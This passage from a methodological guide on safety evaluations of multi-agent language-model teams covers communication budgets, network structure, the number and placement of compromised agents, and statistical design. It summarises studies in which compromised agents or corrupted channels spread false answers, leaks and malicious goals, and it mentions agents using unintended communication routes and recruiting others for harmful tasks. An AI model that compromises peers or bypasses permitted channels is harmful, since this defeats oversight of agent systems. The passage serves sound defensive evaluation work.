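**Message caps** shorten messages where agents have many neighbours. For agents in the complete graph to read only 1,200 tokens each, as in the ring, every message must shrink from 200 tokens to 57. That may remove the reasons a reader would need to spot an error. Caps can also make answers lose their required format. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited answers to 350 tokens on difficult multiple-choice questions, but raised the limit to 1,024 because this happened so often.

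With **sampled neighbours**, messages stay whole, but each agent reads only a few. In the complete graph, each agent could read messages from two randomly chosen agents per round, the same 1,200 tokens as in the ring. If agents draw independently, however, a given agent has no readers in 9% of rounds. To avoid this, the experimenter can draw a random graph in which every agent reads two others and has two readers.

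But sampling removes much of the difference the comparison was meant to test. Agents in both teams now read messages from two colleagues at a time, and the teams differ in whether those colleagues change. This repeats the reshuffled-partners control, which cannot measure the effect of density. Since extra reading is one of the ways density affects a team, an evaluator interested in density should run the complete graph both with and without sampling. The run without sampling gives the total effect, and the run with sampling shows how much remains at an equal reading load.

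Bertalanič and Fortuna let each of ten agents read two, four or nine colleagues. On maths problems, agents adopted their colleagues' most common answer 69.4% of the time after reading two and 73.4% after reading nine. At least in this one small model, agents conformed nearly as often with less than a quarter of the reading.

### The same starting information

Teams that exchange the same number of tokens and messages can still have different information, so the evaluator should also fix which agents see the user's request and which documents and tools each agent receives. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent starts with the same material, messages can't add evidence about the right answer. Messages can still change the outcome by giving agents more to work through or by persuading them.

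When agents start with different information, they may fail to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents some shared clues that pointed to a wrong answer and some private clues that pointed to the right one. The agents sent and read messages but did not pass on most of the useful information. All five mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of problems. The team was right 18.2% of the time, while one agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time.

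A study that tests the effect of false material needs control passages of the same length. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares false passages with relevant true ones, irrelevant true ones and filler, which helps separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of adding text.

### The graph that agents used

A permitted link may carry nothing. *MESA* accordingly distinguishes an agent's position in the declared graph from how much the final output depended on it. Agents may also find routes that nobody intended, like the message board in the OpenAI incident. Evaluators can check for both in four steps:

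1. For each message, log the sender, the round, the length and every agent whose context it entered.
2. Log every write to and read from a shared file or database. If one agent reads what another wrote, draw an arrow from writer to reader.
3. Build the realised network for each run, and for separate periods within long runs.
4. Compare it with the permitted graph. Report the share of permitted links in use, any links outside the permitted graph, and the density and centralisation of both.

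Eight agents that may all message one another have 56 possible one-way links. If the log shows messages on only 14, all to or from the same agent, the team was permitted a complete graph but used a star. In a real case, Destefanis and Aste's teams of sixteen were also permitted a complete graph, but the agents used it very differently and had almost no regular partners.

Measuring the network in separate periods matters because it can change during a run, and a single graph for the whole run would hide the change. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), agents in a simulated email network gradually stopped initiating new exchanges. In *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026), ten agents in a simulated café shifted towards new partners, and one staff member rose from sixth to first in amount of interaction.

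### When the permitted and realised networks differ

If agents used forbidden links, the separation between conditions has failed. The evaluator should block the route they used and rerun every condition, because fixing only one condition would introduce another difference between them.

If agents leave permitted links unused, the evaluator should treat that as a result rather than a fault, keep each run in its assigned condition, and describe the finding as the effect of *allowing* those links. To study the effect of using them, the evaluator can have the software deliver every message automatically, so that agents have no choice about whom to contact.

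Keeping only the runs in which agents used the graph as intended brings back the bias that random assignment removed, because whatever made agents talk more may also have made harm more likely. Suppose 200 runs on a complete graph are split equally between easy tasks, with a 5% harm rate, and hard tasks, with a 35% harm rate. Agents use most of their links in 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard runs, and the links have no effect on harm.

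| Runs on the complete graph | Easy | Hard | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links used | 20 | 80 | 29% |
| Few links used | 80 | 20 | 11% |
| All runs | 100 | 100 | 20% |

A ring given the same tasks also has a harm rate of 20%. Comparing it with all the complete-graph runs correctly shows no difference, but comparing it with only the well-connected ones shows a false increase of 9 percentage points. Adjusting for task difficulty would remove the error in this example, but in practice other causes may be unmeasured. Harmful behaviour can also change who talks to whom, as when an agent that has already begun a harmful task recruits others to help.

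The same problem affects any split based on what happened during a run. Yang and Shi calculate that conversations that ran out of budget account for 74% of the team's average loss, and note that this shows where the loss occurred but not why. They used logs, never success rates, to judge whether each team was working properly. One check required the database agent to carry out at least 90% of the orchestrator's orders exactly as given, but it carried out 25%. Their plan called for a repair and a full rerun. They tested the repair on only a few tasks, so they reported the original results and marked the failed check as a departure from the plan. Keeping only the conversations in which the agent carried out the orders would have made the team appear to work better, and the comparison would no longer have been between runs made comparable by randomisation.

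## Fix the number and position of compromised agents

Many safety evaluations plant one compromised agent in every team. That agent makes up 33% of a team of 3 but 10% of a team of 10. In a star network, it reaches every other agent directly if it is at the centre, but only the central agent if it is at the edge. Unless the evaluator controls both the compromised agent's share of the team and its position, a difference in harm between two teams may come from the strength of the attack rather than from team size or network structure.

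### One compromised agent in teams of different sizes

Suppose a team answers yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without communicating. Each honest agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a compromised agent is always wrong.

| Team size | Compromised agents | Share of team | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 19% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
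| 9 | 1 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 3 | 33% | 11% |

Increasing the team from three agents to nine cuts the error rate from 19% to 0.5% if the number of compromised agents stays at one, but only to 11% if their share stays at a third. With one compromised agent, the team of three fails when either honest agent is wrong, while the team of nine fails only when at least four of its eight honest agents are wrong.

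The number of compromised agents should stay constant when the attacker's reach doesn't grow with the team, for instance when the attacker has stolen one agent's login. The share of compromised agents should stay constant when every new agent brings its own risk, as when each one reads web pages that might contain malicious text. Operators often don't know which case applies to them, so a careful study reports both. If an evaluator already tests teams of 5, 10 and 20 with one compromised agent each, this requires only two more configurations: a team of 10 with two compromised agents and a team of 20 with four, which match the 20% share in the team of 5.

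If an operator can estimate the risk per agent, the two kinds of result combine into one figure:

overall harm rate = Σₘ P(m) × H(n, m)

Here P(m) is the probability that m of the n agents are compromised, and H(n, m) is the harm rate when they are. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the voting team's error rate falls from 9.5% with three agents to 1.6% with nine, even though the chance that at least one agent is compromised rises from 27% to 61%.

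Each team size also needs runs with no compromised agents, because teams make mistakes even without an attacker. If the score is an average over agents, it should leave out the compromised ones. Otherwise, the score can rise with team size even when the attack has not changed any honest agent's answer. For example, if honest agents are right 90% of the time and one compromised agent is always wrong, average accuracy is 60% in a team of 3 and 81% in a team of 10.

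### Hub, leaf or random placement

In a star network, a compromised hub reaches every other agent in one step, while a claim from a compromised leaf (an agent with only one neighbour) gets past the hub only if the hub repeats it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) measured the difference in teams of six, averaging over six families of language models, two datasets and four behaviour styles for the honest agents. After ten rounds, the attack success rate was 65% when the compromised agent was the hub and 24% when it was a leaf. In a complete graph, where all positions are equivalent, the rate was 33%.

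If the evaluator instead picks the compromised agent at random, it is the hub one time in six:

random placement = (1/6) × 65% + (5/6) × 24% = 31%

| Placement in the star | Star | Complete graph | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hub | 65% | 33% | The star is about twice as vulnerable |
| Always a leaf | 24% | 33% | The star is clearly safer |
| Random | 31% | 33% | The two are about the same |

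All three conclusions come from the same two rates for the star. The evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each position, so that readers can weight the positions by their own risks. Placing the compromised agent at the hub represents an attacker who can choose a target, while placing it at random represents faults that are equally likely in any agent. If attacks arrive through outside content, the compromised agent should be one that reads that content.

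Random placement can also create a false effect of team size. Suppose the star's rates stayed at 65% with the hub compromised and 24% with any other agent compromised, whatever the team size. With one compromised agent placed at random, the average rate would still fall from 38% with three agents to 27% with twelve, because the chance of hitting the hub falls from 1/3 to 1/12. Holding the share of compromised agents constant prevents this. With one compromised agent among 6 or two among 12, the chance that the hub is compromised is 1/6.

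In studies of leaks, the target's position matters too. *Topology Matters* placed an attacking agent and a target in teams of six running Llama 3.1 70B. On a ring, the leakage rate was 29.5% when they were neighbours, 15.4% when they were two steps apart and 6.1% when they were opposite each other. On a chain, it fell from 21.8% for one pair of neighbours to 1.3% for the two ends. Chains would therefore appear to leak more than rings if an evaluator compared neighbours on the chain with opposite agents on the ring, but less if the evaluator compared neighbours on both.

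Position may affect when an agent is exposed to a malicious goal more than whether it then adopts it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a malicious goal spread between agents through shared files, and exposed agents adopted it at similar rates wherever they sat in the network. The best-connected agents tended to have earlier turns and so adopt it sooner. A short run may therefore exaggerate the effect of position, so evaluators should report harm at several points in time.

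### A compromised agent in six-agent teams

Two studies seem to disagree about whether dense networks are dangerous. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable to misinformation, and reported a 29.7% drop in performance on a star. The 2025 version added that larger teams are more vulnerable too. But *MESA* found that attacks succeeded about 35% of the time on a chain and only 10% on a mesh.

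Each *NetSafe* team had six agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. Every agent received the same question and answered it alone, then repeatedly read its neighbours' answers and reasons before revising its own. A compromised agent gave a wrong answer and argued for it. The score was the average accuracy of the honest agents on the tenth turn. The table gives the results for 153 true-or-false statements of fact.

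| Graph | Links | Position of the first compromised agent | Honest agents it reaches directly | None compromised | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 1 | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 2 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Binary tree | 5 | Root | 2 | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| "Star" | 10 | Centre | 5 | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Complete | 15 | Any | 5 | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

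The positions come from an appendix on commonsense questions. Its results for a compromised agent at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star are identical to those in the main experiment. The "star" appears to be a wheel, in which the five outer agents also form a ring. Its published efficiency (the average of 1 divided by path length, over all pairs of agents) is 0.833, which matches a wheel with ten links. A plain star with five links would score 0.667.

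The 29.7% figure is a relative drop, from 95.0% on the star network's first turn to 66.8% on its last. The loss is 26 percentage points compared with the same team without a compromised agent.

These results are weak evidence that connectivity itself is harmful. The chain and the tree both have five links, but accuracy was 9 points lower in the tree, where the compromised agent had two neighbours instead of one. In both the wheel and the complete graph, the compromised agent could reach all five honest agents, but accuracy was 14 points higher in the complete graph, which has more links. This is probably because each honest agent in the complete graph also read messages from four other honest agents, so only one message in five came from the compromised agent, compared with one in three in the wheel.

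The results also show why testing with only one number of compromised agents is not enough. With a single compromised agent, the complete graph was the second safest of the five networks. Adding a second lowered its accuracy by another 22 points, compared with 3 on the chain, and left it almost as inaccurate as the wheel. Each honest agent in a complete graph of six agents, two of them compromised, reads two false messages and three honest ones.

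Other tests in the study give mixed support for the claim about connectivity. On maths problems with one compromised agent, the complete graph did best, although only 3 points separated the five graphs. When the researchers repeated the factual test with a Claude 3 model, the wheel was again worst and the chain best, but the ring did worse than the complete graph. With biased statements instead of factual errors, accuracy stayed close to 100% on every graph, so there was little room for the graphs to differ.

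In one test, on the commonsense questions, Yu and colleagues moved the compromised agent from the centre of the wheel to the rim. Accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%, compared with 66.7% for the team without a compromised agent, so position explains little of the loss on that task. The effect may be smaller than in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* because an agent on the rim still has three neighbours. They did not run this test on the factual statements, which produced the 29.7% drop.

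The evidence about team size is weaker still. On the factual statements, the star's accuracy fell from 74.9% with seven honest agents to 71.1% with nine. Both teams had one compromised agent. But accuracy was only 66.8% with five honest agents in the main experiment, so both larger teams did better than the smallest. (The paper's introduction gives the starting point as 75.0%, which is the main table's figure for the tree.) The study also did not hold constant the compromised share, which fell from 17% to 10% as the team grew.

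### A corrupted channel in five-agent teams

*MESA* corrupted messages instead of agents. In its customer-service test, five agents with different roles decided whether to approve or deny requests such as refunds. Each saw only the records its role required. The software targeted every channel in turn, replacing its messages with plausible but false information while all five agents behaved normally. The test used 20 cases and five open models. An attack counted as successful if a correct decision became wrong.

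| | Compromised-agent study | Corrupted-channel study |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | 6 | 5 |
| Chain | 5 two-way links | 4 one-way channels |
| Complete graph | 15 two-way links | 20 one-way channels |
| What the experimenter corrupted | One agent, at the end of the chain | One channel, trying each in turn |
| Share corrupted | 17% of agents on either graph | 25% of channels in the chain, 5% in the mesh |
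| Starting information | Every agent had the whole question | Each role had different facts |
| Score | Average accuracy of honest agents | Final decision, if correct without the attack |
| Result | Accuracy of 84% on the chain, 80% on the complete graph | Attack success of about 35% on the chain, 10% on the mesh |

The two studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Both tested the chain and the mesh, and one found a 4-point advantage for the chain while the other found a 25-point advantage for the mesh. The 29.7% drop came from a third graph.

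### What could explain the disagreement

The difference in dose could explain the mesh's advantage. A compromised agent in a mesh of five controls all four of its outgoing channels, or 20% of the total, close to the 25% that a single channel represents in the chain. Corrupting only one of these channels in the mesh is a much weaker attack, because the sender still tells three other agents the truth. *MESA* did not report a comparison that corrupts all the channels of one agent. It did report a test in which an attacker corrupted three channels while a defence protected two others, and the success rate on the mesh was still only about 7%. This suggests that the mesh's advantage doesn't depend entirely on a small dose, though three channels are only 15% of the total.

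How facts are divided among the agents probably matters as well. If only one agent in a one-way chain has seen the purchase record, later agents cannot check a false message about it. When *MESA*'s agents debated a question that all of them could see, average attack success was at most 7% on any graph. But the debate also used different tasks and identical roles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the facts. Sharing information does not guarantee safety either, since every agent in *NetSafe* had the full question and accuracy still fell.

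The evidence is clearest for placement. The 35% and 10% are averages over all channels, including internal ones that an outsider could corrupt only after breaking into the system or taking over an agent. In another test, *MESA* restricted the attacker to channels that outside content could more easily influence. Baseline attack success was 5% on the chain and 4% on the mesh. The highest rate mentioned was 16%, for a hub-and-spoke team. Most of the chain's disadvantage therefore comes from including the internal channels.

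Neither study tests the effect of the scoring method. Averaging accuracy across agents favours a chain when the compromised agent is at one end, because four of the five honest agents never read its messages directly. If only the final decision is scored, those four agents' accuracy doesn't count unless one of them makes that decision. The effects of one-way links, the number of rounds and the choice of models on this disagreement are also untested.

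Both findings could be true. A dense graph gives a compromised agent more readers, and it gives each reader more ways to detect a corrupted channel. To test this, an evaluator could run a chain and a mesh of five agents with the same model, tasks and two-way links, and vary two things:

- Corrupt either one channel or every outgoing channel of one agent.
- Give every agent all the facts, or divide the facts among them.

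This makes eight conditions. Scoring each run by both the final decision and the average accuracy of honest agents would show how the choice of score affects the results, without requiring more runs. In every condition, the evaluator should rotate the compromised agents through all the positions.

### The same agents in a different order

Position can change a team's decisions even when no agent is compromised. In a May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues simulated decisions on 5,760 loan applications. Four agents acted as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers changed the agents' order while keeping the model, instructions and applications the same.

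| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges, from 67% to above 95% for the smallest model and a 14-point range for Llama 70B, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Even these ranges are too large to be chance variation across so many applications.

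The pattern of links was identical in every order, with each agent reading all those before it, so the differences must come from which role took which place. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. However, changing the order also changes who speaks last and makes the decision. Comparing only orders with the same final agent would separate the two effects.

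In Bajaj and colleagues' experiment, the range for Llama was much smaller at 70B than at 3B. These figures point against their claims that safety depends on interaction structure and not on model scale, and that order matters more with larger models. The experiment shows that order can change decisions, but it doesn't measure how much harm order causes, because an approval is not in itself a harm.

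Removing the order also changes the team's decisions. When the four agents judged each application independently and a fifth combined their views, the small model approved 98% of applications, compared with an average of about 81% across the sequential orders. It also approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores. An evaluator studying a sequential team should keep the sequence and rotate the agents through it.

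Testing all 24 orders of four agents may be too expensive, but four can be enough to balance the positions. If A, B, C and D are the roles, the evaluator can run:

1. A, B, C, D
2. B, D, A, C
3. C, A, D, B
4. D, C, B, A

Across the four orders, each role takes every position once and directly follows every other role once. If one agent is compromised, the evaluator should repeat all four orders with each role compromised in turn, which makes 16 conditions. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake the effect of compromising the risk manager for the effect of compromising whoever speaks first.

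For identical agents on a two-way graph, symmetry reduces the number of placements to test. In a team of six, one compromised agent has two distinct positions in a star, three in a chain and only one in a ring or complete graph. Two compromised agents can occupy 15 pairs of positions, which reduce to two distinct cases in the star, three in the ring and nine in the chain. To estimate the rate under random placement, the evaluator weights each case by the number of pairs it represents. In the star, pairs that include the hub get a total weight of 5/15, and pairs that do not get 10/15.

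## Plan the runs and analyse the results

After choosing the agents, graphs, budgets and tasks, the evaluator still has to decide which combinations to run, in what order and how many times. A hypothetical evaluation shows how these decisions fit together.

### An 18-cell design

Each team receives one of 200 harmful requests. All workers run on the same model and see the whole request. Each worker drafts a response and revises it three times, each time after reading its colleagues' latest drafts. No agent is compromised. The software scores the final response of one worker chosen at random, so an unconnected team has the same expected harm rate at every size.

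The evaluator varies three factors: the number of workers (6, 8 or 12), the wiring rule (ring, 3-regular or complete), and whether messages travel directly or through a relay. In a 3-regular graph, every worker has three neighbours. Such graphs exist only for even numbers of workers, because the neighbour counts must add up to an even number.

| Workers | Ring | 3-regular | Complete | Any of these with a relay |
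|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 edges | 9 edges | 15 edges | 6 edges |
| 8 | 8 edges | 12 edges | 28 edges | 8 edges |
| 12 | 12 edges | 18 edges | 66 edges | 12 edges |

The relay is a language model that restates each message in its own words, because a relay that copied messages exactly should change almost nothing. It handles each message in a fresh call, so its context stays equally short in large and small teams.

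The relay adds one agent and replaces all the edges. Workers can no longer write to one another directly, so the communication graph becomes a star with one edge per worker under every wiring rule. The wiring rule now determines how many colleagues the relay forwards each worker's message to, which is two under the ring rule and all of them under the complete rule. The evaluator should therefore report the star's edges but measure connectivity as the number of colleagues whose messages each worker reads. Each direct team gets an idle extra agent, so the teams have 7, 9 or 13 agents with or without a relay.

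The design can estimate:

- the effect of adding workers when each still reads two or three colleagues, and the total effect of adding workers to a complete graph
- the effect of reading more colleagues at a fixed size, including the shorter paths that come with it
- the effect of the relay
- the interaction between any two of these factors.

The effect of graph shape can be estimated just for the 3-regular graphs, because each team size has only one ring and one complete graph. There are two connected 3-regular graphs for six workers, five for eight and 85 for twelve.

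Unconnected teams of each size add three more conditions outside the grid.

### Deleting cells until size and connectivity merge

A full factorial design runs every combination of its factors, here 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. Suppose the nine direct cells have these harm rates:

| Wiring rule | 6 workers | 8 workers | 12 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| 3-regular | 12% | 14% | 18% |
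| Complete | 16% | 21% | 30% |

Going from 6 to 12 workers adds 4 percentage points on the ring and 14 on the complete graph, so the interaction is 10 points. An evaluator can calculate all three numbers from just the four corner cells (the ring and the complete graph, each at 6 and 12 workers), but those cells don't show the shape of the curves.

Without the complete graph of six workers, the design has only three cells. The evaluator can still see that size adds 4 percentage points on the ring and that connectivity adds 16 points among 12 workers, but can no longer estimate the interaction between size and connectivity. Anyone who assumes there is no interaction will predict a harm rate of 10 + 16 = 26% for the missing cell, where the true rate is 16%.

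Deleting the ring of twelve as well leaves a ring of six at 10% and a complete graph of twelve at 30%. Size could account for all, some or none of the 20-point difference. Size and connectivity are aliased, so more runs of the same two cells would measure the difference more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

The same problem can be harder to see when there are more conditions. For example, size and connectivity both increase from a ring of six agents to a 3-regular graph of eight to a complete graph of twelve. As noted earlier, they also increase together when every run uses a complete graph.

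#### Fractional designs

A fractional factorial design leaves out cells according to a plan, so that the evaluator knows in advance which effects will merge. With two sizes, two wiring rules and the relay, the full design has eight cells. This is one half of it, with harm rates for a relay that has no effect at all:

| Workers | Wiring rule | Messages | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ring | Relay | 10% |
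| 12 | Ring | Direct | 14% |
| 6 | Complete | Direct | 16% |
| 12 | Complete | Relay | 30% |

The relay has no effect, but it appears to add 5 points because the relay teams average 20% and the direct teams 15%. Those 5 points are half of the 10-point interaction between size and connectivity. This happens even though the table looks balanced, with each level of each factor appearing twice.

NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, shows that every main effect in such a half-design cannot be separated from the interaction of the other two factors. The design works only if these interactions are small, an assumption called "sparsity of effects". An evaluator looking for an interaction between size and connectivity cannot make that assumption.

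Fractional designs are more useful when there are many factors. A full design for six two-level factors needs 64 cells, while a standard quarter fraction needs 16. In the quarter fraction, main effects are confounded only with interactions among three or more factors, although some two-factor interactions are confounded with each other. This is good enough for identifying which factors to study in a full design.

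### Run order, days and model versions

If the evaluator runs all the small teams before the large ones, any change to the model service in between will look like an effect of team size.

Blocking the runs by day keeps a model update from biasing the comparisons between cells. The evaluator divides the 200 requests among ten days and runs each day's 20 requests in all 18 cells, randomising the order of the day's 360 runs. An update between the fifth and sixth days then affects half of the runs in every cell, so its average effect cancels out of the comparisons. The software should request a fixed model version and log the version it receives. If the version changes during a day, the evaluator should repeat that day's runs.

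It is also worth repeating a few requests every day, since Destefanis and Aste found that two collections of one configuration can disagree.

Every cell gets the same 200 requests, so no cell can look safer because it happened to receive easier ones. Some requests may be related, and treating them as independent can understate the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value). In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages. If the 200 requests are 20 requests worded ten ways each, the evaluator should treat each group of ten as one cluster.

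### Why 500 runs on one random graph are one graph

An evaluation produces data at several levels. Agents write messages, teams of agents make up runs, and many runs may share a graph. The relevant sample size is the number of independent units at the level the claim is about.

Agents in the same run are not independent, because they read one another's output. A run with 12 workers therefore gives 12 final responses but counts as one observation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) follow this rule in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model a short personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about a budget. On average, these copies changed their answers more than copies that had the same private instructions but no conversation. In one of the two scenarios, all eight runs with conversation showed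 more change than any of the five runs without.

To test whether this could be chance, the researchers compared whole runs. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and only one is as extreme as the result, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. (Copies that spent the time writing alone also changed a good deal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from talking to others.)

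The same arithmetic sets a minimum number of graphs. With three graphs under each of two wiring rules, the six graphs can be divided between the rules in only 20 ways, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With four graphs under each rule, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

Runs on the same graph share that graph's peculiarities. Suppose random 3-regular graphs have an average harm rate of 20%, and the rates of individual graphs vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the estimated average is then

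√(variance between graphs / number of graphs + variance between runs / total number of runs)

| Graphs | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 1.9 points |

Doing ten times as many runs on one graph barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 500 runs over ten graphs cuts it by more than half. An evaluator who tested one graph and ignored the variation between graphs would report an error of 1.8 points, about a third of the true figure. The 500 runs still measure that graph well, which is enough if an operator will use it.

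In the 18-cell design, the evaluator can run both 3-regular graphs of six workers on 100 requests each, all five graphs of eight workers on 40 each, and ten randomly chosen graphs of twelve workers on 20 each. The direct and relay teams should use the same graph-request pairs.

#### Eight graphs and hundreds of games

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) calculated their results at both levels. They tested whether groups earn less on graphs with longer paths. They placed 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on the eight graphs from Mason and Watts's experiment and gave them a similar search game, with payoffs from 0 to 100.

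In 232 of the original human games, each extra step of average path length was associated with a loss of 4.65 points. The p-value was 0.010 when He and colleagues treated each game as a separate observation, but 0.082 when they used one average per graph. Both calculations give the same loss, but the claim that long paths in general cause it is weaker because it depends on only eight graphs.

The language-model agents lost 1.37 points per step when instructed to start at random locations, with a p-value of 0.003 either way. The researchers used the same 60 landscapes on every graph, so differences in difficulty between landscapes largely cancelled out of the graph averages. Their graph-level analysis has 24 rows for only eight graphs, one for each graph at each of three difficulty levels, so it may slightly overstate the evidence.

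### The regression model

A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate all the effects at once. It predicts the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that a run ends in harm:

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁N + β₂K + β₃S + β₄R + β₅NK + β₆NR + β₇KR + β₈NS + β₉SR + day + u(task) + v(graph)

- N is size, measured as log₂(workers/8), so one unit is a doubling.
- K is connectivity, measured as log₂(colleagues read/3).
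- S is shape, here the number of triangles in the graph minus the average for the tested graphs of the same size and wiring rule.
- R is −½ for direct messages and +½ for the relay.

The model starts from a baseline and adds an effect for each factor. The product terms, such as NK, let one factor's effect depend on another. The last three terms account for differences between days, for requests that are riskier than others, and for graphs that are riskier than expected from their measured properties.

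The model has no KS term because triangles vary only among the 3-regular graphs, where every worker reads three colleagues. The design therefore cannot show whether the effect of shape depends on connectivity. The model also leaves out three-factor interactions, which would take far more runs to estimate.

The coefficient β₁ is the effect of doubling the number of workers while each reads three colleagues, averaged over direct and relay teams. If the evaluator measured connectivity as density instead, the size coefficient would be roughly β₁ + β₂, because doubling a team at constant density also roughly doubles the number of colleagues each worker reads. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that coding a two-condition variable such as the relay as −½ and +½ makes the other main effects averages over both conditions, while coding it as 0 and 1 makes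 them effects in the condition coded 0.

#### Random effects for tasks and graphs

The terms u and v are random effects, so the model treats the tasks and graphs as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. For ordinary evaluations, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because evaluators want results that hold for similar items and wordings, and models as fixed, because evaluators choose them deliberately. Size and the relay are fixed effects here because they are also chosen deliberately.

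*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) recommends mixed models for AI benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. Confidence intervals are wider for the broader measure, and two AI models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the broader measure. An evaluator of teams has to decide whether the results should cover only the graphs and tasks tested or all graphs and tasks of that kind.

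With only a few graphs, the estimate of variation between them will be imprecise. In a simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. If connectivity or the relay affects some requests more than others, the evaluator should also let those effects vary by task. Otherwise the intervals will be too narrow.

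#### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether connectivity and team size interact can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose connectivity raises the harm rate from 10% to 20% in small teams and from 20% to 36% in large ones. The increase is 10 percentage points in small teams and 16 in large ones, but the odds of harm rise by a factor of 2.25 in both, so the interaction in the logistic model is zero. Operators usually care about how many runs end in harm, so the evaluator should use the fitted model to calculate a harm rate for each cell and report differences in percentage points alongside the coefficients.

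### How many runs

For two groups of independent runs with harm rates p₁ and p₂ and an average rate of p̄, the standard formula, which *Statistical primer* gives for medical trials, is

runs per group = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets power at 80%, which means that four out of five such experiments would detect the difference. For 20% against 10%, the formula gives

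(0.990 + 0.420)² / 0.01 = 199

or about 200 runs in each group and 400 in all. Smaller differences cost much more. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* works out that telling 10% from 5% takes 433 in each group. At the other extreme, Destefanis and Aste note that ten runs leave a margin of about 30 points around a single success rate.

#### Interactions

If connectivity adds 10 points to the harm rate in large teams and nothing in small ones, the interaction is 10 points. Its standard error is twice that of connectivity's average effect, because the estimate combines four harm rates, each from a quarter of the runs, instead of two, each from half. Matching the smaller standard error takes four times as many runs, or about 1,600 in all.

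Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many runs, or about 6,400. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the interaction estimates that reach significance in that experiment would be more than three times too large on average.

A factorial design recovers some of the cost, because every run contributes to several comparisons. Running 200 requests in 18 cells takes 3,600 runs. At harm rates around 15%, these are the smallest effects the design can detect with 80% power, if all runs are independent:

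| Comparison | Runs | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relay against direct | 1,800 against 1,800 | 3.3 points |
| 12 workers against 6 | 1,200 against 1,200 | 4.1 points |
| Complete against ring | 1,200 against 1,200 | 4.1 points |
| Interaction of the last two | 400 in each of four groups | 10 points |
| Change in that interaction with a relay | 200 in each of eight groups | 20 points |

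Evaluators sometimes infer an interaction because one result is significant and another is not, a mistake that the statistics blog Data Colada warns against. It would be easy to make this mistake with the search game. Without the instruction to start at random, nearly all of the agents' first choices were the centre of the grid, and path length had no significant effect, with a loss of 0.41 points per step. With the instruction, the loss was 1.37 points per step.

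He and colleagues conclude that randomising the start recovers the effect of path length. But the two losses differ by 0.96 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 2.0 if the two estimates are independent, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The evidence that the instruction raised payoffs overall is much stronger, because the instruction added 9.4 points, over three times the whole range of the path-length effect.

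#### What pairing by task saves

When both teams face the same requests, the evaluator can compare them request by request. Suppose 100 requests go to a ring and a complete graph, with harm rates of 10% and 20%:

| | Complete graph does harm | Complete graph does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ring does harm | 8 | 2 |
| Ring does no harm | 12 | 78 |

Only the 14 requests on which the teams differ carry information about which is more dangerous. If the outcomes were independent, they would differ on 26 requests for the same 10-point gap, with more noise around it. The saving depends on the correlation between the two teams' outcomes:

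| Correlation | Requests needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
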